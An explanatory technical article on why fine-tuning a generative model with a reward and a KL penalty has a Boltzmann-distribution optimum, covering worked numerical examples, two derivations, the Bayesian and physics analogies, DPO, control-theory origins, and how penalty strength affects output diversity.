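# Why fine-tuning on a reward with a KL penalty leads to a Boltzmann distribution

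## What does fine-tuning with a reward and a penalty optimise?

A generative model produces text, images or other data by drawing at random from a probability distribution. Developers first train it on many examples, so that its outputs come to resemble them. They then often fine-tune it using a reward, which is a number that scores each output. The reward might be high for a helpful answer, or for a molecule with a wanted property. Training on reward alone can make outputs repetitive and less fluent, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the model it was before fine-tuning.

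For a given reward and penalty strength, one distribution gives the best trade-off between reward and penalty. Physicists call its form the Boltzmann distribution, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who formulated it in 1868 while studying gases in thermal equilibrium.

### A language model as a distribution over whole outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write an answer, software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, until the draw yields a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is therefore a product:

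π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that most modern language models have this structure. The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly. If every token in a 200-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability below one in a billion. The mathematics therefore mostly uses logarithms of probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied.

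The symbol π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of from examples to copy. A policy is the rule by which the system picks its actions. A robot picks many actions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Fine-tuning a language model is usually simpler. Lambert describes a set-up in which the whole answer counts as a single action, earns a single reward, and doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The policy is then the distribution π(y|x) over complete answers.

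Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, which moves probability from some answers to others. It adds no new answers, because the model already gives every possible string of tokens some probability, though nearly all of these strings are gibberish with a minute probability. Alongside the policy, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from when fine-tuning began, called the reference model, π_ref. The reference model has typically been pretrained on a large body of text, which produces a base model, and often then trained on example answers as well.

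### Where the reward comes from

The reward r(x,y) is one number for an answer y to a prompt x. Developers obtain it in two main ways.

One is to learn it from people. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which of the two they prefer, and train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the choices. The usual recipe assumes that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

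e^{r₁} / (e^{r₁} + e^{r₂})

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Only the difference between the rewards enters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. A reward model of this kind is a stand-in for human preferences, and an imperfect one.

The other way is to check the answer automatically. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), typical checkers are programs that compare an answer with the known solution, apply fixed rules or run tests on code. A reward computed this way is called a verifiable reward. In the simplest version, used in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lambert describes training on verifiable rewards as the newest of the standard stages of fine-tuning, used mainly for domains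 such as mathematics and code.

The kind of reward matters for variety because it affects how often different answers tie. A learned reward model can give any number, so exact ties are rare, whereas ties are common with a correct-or-incorrect check because every correct answer gets a reward of 1.

### Why reward alone sets no value on variety

Suppose that developers maximised the reward and nothing else. The quantity to maximise would be the expected reward, the average over the policy's own answers:

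E[r(x,y)] = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y)

An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. It equals that value exactly when all the probability is on top-scoring answers, no matter how the probability is divided among them.

The prompt "Name a prime number between 10 and 15" has two correct answers, 11 and 13, each with a reward of 1. A policy that always answers 11 has the same expected reward, 1, as a policy that answers 11 half the time and 13 the other half.

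What separates these two policies is their entropy, the standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads:

H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The policy that always answers 11 has an entropy of 0, and the even split has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69 nats. A policy spread evenly over k answers has an entropy of log k. The problem is that the expected reward has no entropy term.

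If 11 earned a reward of 1.00 and 13 earned even slightly less, say 0.99, the only optimal policy would always answer 11. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that better exploration or a better reward would not prevent this loss of variety. Even if training tried every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would still put all its probability on the top-scoring text or texts.

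Expected reward gives no credit for a second good answer, and whether that is a defect depends on the use. Someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best one, and Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for this view. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Their reply has some force, but it concerns what people want from a model, and the mathematical point about expected reward holds either way.

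An objective that ranks two policies equally might still, in practice, leave an initial mixture of answers as it found it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it does not. They study an idealised learner that has one adjustable score per outcome, turns the scores into probabilities, and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. In their equation, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

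p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose the model starts by answering 11 with probability 0.4 and 13 with probability 0.2, and gives wrong answers the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The two products are 0.16 and 0.08. The more common correct answer therefore pulls ahead of the other, although the two earn the same. The drift slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero, but nothing in the expected reward reverses it. A real language model shares its parameters across all its answers, so the equation describes a tendency and is no exact forecast.

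### Measuring how far the policy has moved

To penalise departures from the reference model, one needs a number for the size of the departure. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions q and p it is the average, under q, of log q minus log p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) [log q(y) − log p(y)]

Consider a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the fine-tuned policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

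KL(policy‖reference) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

The contribution of B is negative because the policy gives B less probability than the reference model does, but the total is positive. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives a family of results from this one fact, including the optimum of the penalised objective.

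The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Swapping them in the example gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. The fine-tuning penalty puts the policy first, so the average is over answers that the policy produces, and software can estimate it by sampling those answers.

A policy that always gives the same answer y has a KL divergence of −log π_ref(y|x) from the reference model. This is 0.69 nats if the reference model gives that answer half the time, but 100 nats if it gives the answer with probability e^{−100}, a probability that is not unusual for a long text. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives positive probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. Theorists usually exclude this case by assuming, as the momentum paper does, that the reference model gives every answer a positive probability.

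### The penalised objective

Fine-tuning with a reward and a penalty looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))

The dot stands for all possible answers at once. In practice, developers average the expression over a collection of prompts. The number β, which must be positive, sets the strength of the penalty, which subtracts β points of reward for each nat of divergence from the reference model. As Lambert describes, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and a smaller one leaves more freedom to raise the reward.

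Suppose the reward is 1 for answer A to the earlier prompt and 0 for answer B. With β = 0.5, three candidate policies compare as follows.

| Probability of A / B | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 (the reference model) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.716 |
| 1 / 0 | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.653 |

The policy that always gives the better answer no longer maximises the objective. Raising the probability of that answer from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.1 to the expected reward but 0.16 to the penalty. At β = 0.1, the same change would increase the reward by more than the penalty.

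The penalty also breaks the tie between 11 and 13. Suppose the reference model again answers 11 with probability 0.4 and 13 with probability 0.2. Among policies that never answer wrongly, the one that always says 11 has a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the reference model. An even split has 0.57, and a two-to-one split, as in the reference model, has the lowest, 0.51. So the penalty favours keeping the reference model's mix of correct answers over giving only one of them or making the mix more even.

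One can see the reason by splitting the penalty in two:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y|x)]

The first term is the policy's entropy, which favours spreading probability over many answers. The second favours answers that are probable under the reference model (for a language model, mostly fluent text). Without the second term, spreading probability over gibberish would lower the penalty.

### What the regulariser is

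Fine-tuning maximises the reward, while the KL penalty regularises the optimisation, meaning that it holds the solution back from extremes. The phrase "reward-regularised fine-tuning" can be misread as saying that the reward is the regulariser. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), which deals with models that generate images, fine-tuning likewise adapts the model to the reward, and regularisation limits how far it deviates from the pretrained distribution.

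*Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the same objective "entropy-regularized reward maximization". Taken literally, this name fits only when the reference model is uniform. If the reference model gives each of k outputs the same probability, then KL(π‖π_ref) equals log k − H(π), as Dymetman notes, so penalising the divergence rewards entropy. In language-model fine-tuning, the reference model is far from uniform, so "entropy" has to mean entropy relative to the reference model.

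### The Boltzmann distribution in physics

Physicists met a similar trade-off much earlier. An atom in contact with surroundings at temperature T exchanges energy with them and can turn up in any of several states. In equilibrium, the probability of state i depends on its energy E_i:

p_i = exp(−E_i / k_B T) / Z, where Z = Σ_j exp(−E_j / k_B T)

Boltzmann's constant, k_B, converts temperature into units of energy. The sum Z, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

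The smallest example has two states, one with energy 0 and one with a higher energy Δ. The University of Texas physics notes *Two-State System* give the probability of the upper state as 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/k_B T)). When k_B T equals Δ, this probability is 0.27. At a fifth of that temperature it is 0.007, so the system is almost certainly in the lower state. At ten times the original temperature it is 0.475, and it stays below one half at every positive temperature. The distribution is concentrated on the lowest energy when the temperature is low and spreads out as the temperature rises. Only differences in energy matter, because adding a constant to every energy multiplies each state's weight and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

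Machine learning uses the Boltzmann formula without its physical meaning. In an energy-based model, "energy" is any score that is low for plausible or desirable outputs, and the probability of an output is proportional to the exponential of minus its energy. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that rewards enter such a model with the opposite sign to costs, so a high reward means a low energy. They also warn that the partition function Z is often impossible to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, and Z has a term for each.

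The penalised objective also leads to a Boltzmann distribution. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) describes an optimum in which the reward acts as negative energy and the reference model supplies the base measure, the weight each output has before the reward is applied. The penalty strength β takes the place of k_B T. In physics, the base measure corresponds to the number of states that share an energy. The chance of finding the atom at that energy grows with this number.

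## Why is the best policy a Boltzmann distribution?

For a given prompt x, exactly one policy maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Dividing by the partition function Z(x) then gives π*, the target distribution of the training.

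In this example, a prompt has four possible answers. The reference model usually gives A, which has a reward of 0, and rarely gives D, which has the highest reward. The calculation below uses β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward r | exp(r) | Probability × exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.239 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.390 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.408 | 0.195 |
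| D | 0.05 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.369 | 0.177 |

The four products add up to Z ≈ 2.093, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. D becomes three and a half times as probable, but it is still the least probable answer because it started out so rare. B and C have equal rewards, so B stays twice as probable as C. The mean reward rises from 0.55 to 0.94, with a KL divergence of 0.20 nats.

Z drops out of any comparison between two answers:

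π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

### A derivation with Lagrange multipliers

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the formula with calculus. Fix the prompt and write q(y) for the probability that a candidate policy gives to answer y. The quantity to maximise is

J(q) = Σ_y q(y) r(y) − β Σ_y q(y) log(q(y)/π_ref(y))

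The probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot all vary freely. Lagrange's method deals with this by adding a term μ(1 − Σ_y q(y)), where μ is an unknown number called the multiplier. One can then differentiate with respect to each q(y) separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r(y) − β log(q(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − μ = 0

and solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−1 − μ/β)

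The last factor is the same for every answer. The probabilities add up to 1 only if this factor equals 1/Z, which yields π*.

The condition means that all answers have the same net reward at the optimum. The net reward of an answer y is r(y) − β log(q(y)/π_ref(y)), which is its reward minus a penalty for how far its probability has risen above the reference value. If one answer had a higher net reward than another, moving a little probability from the other answer to it would improve the objective. In the example, A's net reward is 0 + 0.738 = 0.738 and D's is 2 − 1.262 = 0.738. B and C also have a net reward of 0.738.

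Fan points out that the entropy term is strictly concave, so the objective has a single peak, and a point where the derivative is zero must be the maximum. The maximum can't lie at the edge, where some possible answer has probability zero. As q(y) falls towards zero, the net return on y grows without limit, so giving that answer a little probability back would increase the objective.

### A derivation without calculus

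A shorter route starts from π* and measures how far any other policy q is from it. By the definition of π*, log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Putting this into the KL divergence gives

KL(q‖π*) = KL(q‖π_ref) − E_q[r]/β + log Z

where E_q[r] is the mean reward under q. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖π*)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves the result this way. Since β log Z doesn't depend on q, the only way to raise the objective is to reduce the divergence from π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = π*. So π* is the only optimal policy, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z.

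In the example, the mean reward minus the penalty is 0.9376 − 0.1992 = 0.7384, which equals log Z. The identity also gives exactly how far any other policy falls short of this value.

| Policy | Mean reward | KL from reference | Objective J | β KL(q‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.550 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.188 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.000 | 0.311 | 0.689 | 0.050 |
| Always D | 2.000 | 2.996 | −0.996 | 1.734 |
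| π* | 0.938 | 0.199 | 0.738 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 0.738 in every row, apart from rounding. The policy that always gives D, the answer with the highest reward, does far worse than the reference model because the reference model so rarely gives D.

The identity expresses the objective using the policy's divergence from the target, instead of its divergence from the reference model, which the penalty uses. Maximising the objective therefore means minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(policy‖target). Seen this way, fine-tuning fits the policy to the target distribution, although it looks like a search for high-scoring answers.

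π* also has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any policy with the same mean reward, a result Dymetman derives in a more general form. A policy with the same mean reward and a smaller divergence would have a higher objective than π*, which is impossible because π* maximizes the objective. For example, a policy that answers D outright 27% of the time and uses the reference model otherwise also reaches a mean reward of 0.94, but its divergence is 0.33 nats, compared with 0.20 for π*.

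### The conditions

Z must be finite. Dymetman notes that this is automatic if there are finitely many outputs or if the reward has an upper limit. A cap on answer length or a correct-or-incorrect reward is enough. If neither condition holds, Z can be infinite. Suppose the reference model writes an answer of n tokens with probability 2^{−n}, and the reward is one point per token. Then Z is the sum of (e^{1/β}/2)^n over all lengths n, which is infinite whenever β is at most 1/log 2, about 1.44. No best policy exists for these values of β, because the policy can raise the objective without limit by writing ever longer answers.

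The target gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference model, because multiplying zero by an exponential leaves zero, however high the reward. A language model gives every string some probability, so answers are rarely ruled out completely, but very unlikely ones nearly are. If one answer is e^{100} times less likely than another under the reference model, its reward must be 100β higher for the two to be equally likely under the target.

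Both derivations also let q be any distribution, which makes it possible to solve for each prompt separately even though developers average the objective over many prompts. A real policy is a neural network with a limited number of parameters shared across all prompts, and Korbak and colleagues observe that π* may lie outside the set of distributions such a network can represent. The identity still applies in that case, so the best representable policy is the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the target, averaged over prompts.

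The Boltzmann form comes from the objective, and Tan and Hong stress that it does not depend on any particular training algorithm. Fan cautions that many practical algorithms optimise a substitute for the objective, so they may not reach the Boltzmann distribution. The exponential form is specific to the KL divergence, and Dai and Du show that other divergences from the same broad family lead to different forms.

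### Energy, temperature and free energy

The correspondence with physics extends beyond energy and temperature to entropy and free energy.

| Physics | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| State | Answer y |
| Energy | −r, the negative of the reward |
| Number of states that share an energy | π_ref, the base measure |
| k_B T | β |
| Entropy | −KL(policy‖reference) |
| Free energy, −k_B T log Z | −β log Z |

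The free energy of a physical system is its average energy minus its temperature times its entropy. At a fixed temperature, the system is in equilibrium when its free energy is lowest. Under the translation, the free energy of a policy is −E[r] + β KL(policy‖reference), which is the penalised objective with its sign reversed. So maximising the objective is the same as minimising the free energy, and the minimum is −β log Z, or −0.738 in the example. Dymetman points out that physicists call this fact the variational free energy principle and probability theorists call it the Gibbs variational principle.

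We can also drop the base measure by moving the reference model into the energy, which then becomes −r − β log π_ref. The four answers then have energies of 0.69, 0.20, 0.90 and 1.00, and B, the most probable answer under π*, has the lowest. Dai and Du treat the two versions as equivalent and find the base measure more convenient when a good starting distribution is available. Another reason to keep the base measure separate here is that the energy is then −r at every temperature, just as an atom's energy levels don't depend on temperature. The combined energy contains β, so it changes with the temperature.

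Physicists usually write β for the inverse temperature, 1/(k_B T), but in fine-tuning β plays the role of k_B T. Rahme and Adams (2019) use the physics convention in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*. They define the energy of each sequence of actions as minus its total reward, and recover the expected reward as the derivative of log Z with respect to inverse temperature.

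Their example shows why the Boltzmann distribution has to cover complete outputs. There are three possible first moves. The first leads to two endings worth 1 point each, the second to one ending worth 1 point, and the third to one ending worth nothing. At very low temperature, a Boltzmann distribution over complete paths spreads evenly over the three good endings, so it picks the first move with probability 2/3. A rule based only on the expected reward after each move gives the first two moves probability 1/2 each, because their expected rewards are equal. A language model that applied the exponential to the expected reward at each token would make the same mistake, because it wouldn't account for how many good answers each token leads to.

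The analogy with physics is only mathematical. Fine-tuning has no heat bath, meaning surroundings at a measurable temperature with which the model exchanges energy. Developers choose β, and no law of thermodynamics drives training towards equilibrium. A trained language model also writes each answer from scratch, rather than moving from one complete answer to another as an atom moves between states.

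### The reference model as a prior

In Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each possibility is its prior probability multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence given that possibility, and then renormalised. Korbak and colleagues interpret the target distribution π* as a posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

For this to hold literally, exp(r/β) has to be a probability, so the rewards cannot be positive. Korbak and colleagues assume this in their proof. If the reward has a maximum, we can meet this condition by subtracting that maximum from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged. In the example, subtracting 2 turns the rewards into −2, −1, −1 and 0, and the exponentials into 0.135, 0.368, 0.368 and 1. If a judge accepts each answer with the corresponding probability, about 28% of the reference model's answers are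 accepted, and the accepted ones follow π* exactly. For example, A makes up 0.5 × 0.135 / 0.283 of them, or 0.239.

How well the Bayesian interpretation fits depends on the reward. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is exactly the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A reward model trained on human choices fits less neatly. With the usual training method, exp(r₁ − r₂) is the odds that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2. At β = 1, π* multiplies the reference model's odds by the judge's odds. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the judge's odds, as if the same evidence had been observed ten times. Probability theory gives no reason to choose this particular β. Fan therefore calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and π* a Gibbs posterior, a generalisation of the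 Bayesian one.

The identity for J also has a Bayesian interpretation. Dividing it by β gives log Z = J(q)/β + KL(q‖π*), so J(q)/β can never exceed log Z. Statisticians call this kind of bound an evidence lower bound, and fitting a distribution by raising the bound is called variational inference. For Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit is that this view separates choosing a target from trying to reach it. If a model is disappointing, its target may not have captured what people wanted, or training may have missed a good target, and these problems need different fixes.

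Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without the KL penalty makes models degenerate. Generative Distributional Control fits a policy to a target distribution without being equivalent to reinforcement learning, and it obtains comparable results. They conclude that the results come from fitting a target distribution.

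This is a good argument for having a target distribution, but it doesn't establish that the reference model is the right prior. Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty preserves variety and, more practically, keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. If the penalty is only a safeguard against a faulty reward, it can be weakened as the reward improves, and anyone who still wants varied answers could add that goal to the objective directly. But if the reference model is a good prior in its own right, the penalty should remain even with a perfect reward. The algebra is the same in both cases, so it can't show which justification is right.

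Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little help in choosing settings such as β. They also say it doesn't yet explain why mean reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model during training, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. The Boltzmann formula partly explains this. For small departures from the reference model, the gain in mean reward under π* is approximately σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. In the four-answer example, this approximation gives 0.37, and the actual gain is 0.39. But a policy need not pass through Boltzmann distributions during training, so the formula alone doesn't explain the pattern.

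### Recovering the reward from the policy

One can also solve the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

For answer D, this gives 1.262 + 0.738 = 2, as it should. The optimal policy and the reference model therefore determine every reward up to a constant shared by all answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant doesn't affect the optimal policy.

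Any policy π that gives every answer a positive probability is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref). The subtitle of "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" refers to this result. The paper also shows that each set of rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt contains exactly one reward of this form.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, uses the inverted formula to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The difficulty with the formula is Z(x), which is too expensive to compute for a language model. But the usual model of human choices depends only on the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) appears in both, so it cancels:

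P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

Here σ(u) is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^{−u}). For D against A, the difference is 1.262 − (−0.738) = 2.000, and σ(2) is 0.88. The rewards, 2 and 0, also differ by 2, so they give the same probability.

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and adjusts its parameters to maximize the probability of the recorded human choices. For each comparison, the loss is the negative log of the probability above, with the preferred answer as y₁. Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, and the step is larger when the current policy ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting.

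The conventional method trains a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning, which requires fresh samples from the policy throughout. DPO needs neither step. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of texts better than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and matched or improved the quality of summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the closed-form optimum DPO's key idea.

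DPO is exactly equivalent to the penalised objective only under favourable conditions. It relies on an assumed model of human choice. A finite set of comparisons determines only the relative probabilities of answers that people actually compared, and the rest depends on how the network generalises. If the data contain only one verdict on each pair, the loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other, whatever the value of β, so a policy free to take any form has no finite optimum.

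### From control theory to language models

The formula appeared in control theory, the study of how to steer a system at the lowest cost, in the 2000s, before it was applied to fine-tuning language models. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen, 2005) considers steering a system subject to random noise, where the cost of control grows with the square of the effort. Finding the lowest achievable cost normally means solving a nonlinear differential equation. Kappen wrote that cost as minus a temperature times the logarithm of a new function, which satisfies a linear equation. This method requires control to have a lower cost in the directions where the noise is strong.

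The lowest cost is then a free energy, equal to minus the temperature times the logarithm of a partition sum over all possible trajectories, with the noise level as the temperature. Under Kappen's condition, the cost of steering equals the temperature times the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered trajectories. The problem therefore has the same KL-penalised objective as fine-tuning, with the unsteered system as the reference model.

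A longer paper, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, illustrates the effect of noise with a spider walking home. A sober spider should take the short way over a narrow bridge, but a drunk one should walk around the lake. Kappen did not claim to be the first to use the logarithm, which goes back to Schrödinger and which Fleming brought into control theory in 1978.

*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2007) made the KL divergence explicit. A system moves at random between a finite number of states, going from state i to state j with probability p_ij. A controller may change these probabilities at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new and the old ones, and each state visited adds its own cost. Todorov used Lagrange multipliers to show that the best new probabilities are proportional to p_ij exp(−v(j)), where v(j) is the lowest expected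 total cost from state j onwards. The original probabilities correspond to π_ref in fine-tuning, and transitions that were impossible remain so. Todorov noted the resemblance to a Gibbs distribution, another name for the Boltzmann distribution, with v as the energy.

*What is value* traces the Bayesian interpretation to Cooper and Shachter, who replaced the reward in a decision problem with an auxiliary random variable and conditioned on the desired observations. Dayan and Hinton, and later Toussaint and Storkey, turned the idea into methods for reinforcement learning.

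According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tuned language models largely rediscovered these results on their own. Some links to the earlier work remained. Korbak and colleagues mention that Jaques and colleagues used the penalised objective in 2017, and by 2019 called it "KL-control", a name from control theory. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman made an exponential target the explicit goal of training in 2021, and the paper by Korbak and colleagues followed a year later. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work for the optimum. They rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which avoided the need to compute Z.

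## How does the penalty strength change the spread of outputs?

Each choice of penalty strength β gives a different target distribution π*. Weakening the penalty always allows more reward and a larger move away from the reference model, but the spread of outputs can grow before it shrinks.

The formulas are easier to work with in terms of the inverse temperature λ = 1/β. For a fixed prompt, write π_λ for the target:

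π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z(λ)

At λ = 0, this distribution is the same as the reference model's, and weakening the penalty raises λ. In the four-answer example, A has a reward of 0, B and C each have a reward of 1, and D has a reward of 2. As λ rises, the distribution over these answers changes as follows.

| β | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
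| Reference model (λ = 0) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.338 | 0.169 | 0.416 | 1.34 | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.942 | 1.94 | 2.65 | 0.26 |

At β = 1, the probability is spread more evenly across the four answers than in the reference model. At β = 0.2, answer D has 94% of the probability.

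### How fast reward and divergence rise

When λ increases slightly, the probability of each output changes at the rate

dπ_λ(y)/dλ = π_λ(y) · (r(y) − m)

where m is the current mean reward. Outputs that score above the mean gain probability and those below it lose some. The mean itself keeps rising, so an output can gain at first and lose later. B, with a reward of 1, gains until the mean reaches 1, at β ≈ 0.87, and then declines.

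The same rule gives the rate of change for the average of any quantity f(y):

dE[f]/dλ = E[f · (r − m)] = Cov(f, r)

The covariance is positive if f tends to be high where the reward is high, and negative if it tends to be low there. All averages here are under π_λ. If f is the reward itself, the covariance becomes the variance:

dm/dλ = Var(r)

As 1/β increases, the target's mean reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the target. A variance is never negative, so a weaker penalty never lowers the mean reward. The gain slows when most of the probability is on outputs with similar rewards. In the example, the variance falls from 0.35 under the reference model to 0.06 at β = 0.2, where little reward is left to gain.

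For the divergence, put the formula for π_λ into the definition of KL. This gives KL(π_λ‖π_ref) = λm − log Z(λ). The derivative of log Z is m, so

dKL/dλ = m + λ Var(r) − m = λ Var(r)

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses this short proof to show that the divergence never falls as λ rises.

Dividing one rate by the other shows that, along the family of targets, divergence grows by λ = 1/β nats per extra point of mean reward, the same rate at which the penalised objective trades one against the other. The first gains in reward therefore add little divergence. Going from the reference model to β = 2 adds 0.19 points of reward and 0.05 nats of divergence, whereas going from β = 0.5 to β = 0.2 adds 0.60 points and 1.85 nats.

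*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) notes that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target can't change any output's probability by more than a factor of e^{1/β}, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This is because exp(r/β) and Z both lie between 1 and e^{1/β}. The bound also means that the KL divergence can't exceed 1/β nats.

This ceiling is often far above the actual divergence, because it doesn't depend on which outputs have high rewards. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) demonstrated this in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, using eight possible outputs. They kept the reference model and the range of rewards fixed, and moved the high rewards in steps from common outputs to rare ones. The divergence was fairly small when the reference model favoured the high-reward outputs, and much larger when they were rare.

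### Why the spread can grow before it shrinks

The KL penalty splits into an entropy term and a term for probability under the reference model, so the entropy of the target is

H(π_λ) = −E[log π_ref(y)] − KL(π_λ‖π_ref)

Both parts have known rates of change, which gives

dH/dλ = −Cov(log π_ref, r) − λ Var(r)

The second term can only lower the entropy, but it is zero at the reference model and matters only as λ grows. The sign of the first term depends on whether common or rarer outputs tend to score higher. If rarer outputs do, the covariance is negative and the entropy rises at first.

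In the example, entropy rises before it falls. Under the reference model the covariance is −0.32, so entropy starts to rise at 0.32 nats per unit of λ. At β = 1 the two terms are +0.46 and −0.41 and nearly cancel. Entropy peaks at 1.34 nats when β ≈ 0.87, where A and D are equally likely. This is close to log 4 ≈ 1.39, the maximum for four answers. As β decreases further, the probability of D approaches 1 and entropy falls towards zero.

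Swapping the rewards of A and D makes the most common answer also the best. The covariance changes sign, and the entropy falls from the start. At β = 1 the entropy is already down to 0.77 nats, although the divergence from the reference model is only 0.13 nats, less than the 0.20 in the original example. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the outputs are still varied.

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines how slightly raising the score of one candidate token changes the entropy H of a single token choice. Entropy increases if the candidate's probability is below e^{−H} and decreases if it is above. The quantity e^H acts as an effective number of options, so the threshold is the probability each option would have if that many were equally likely.

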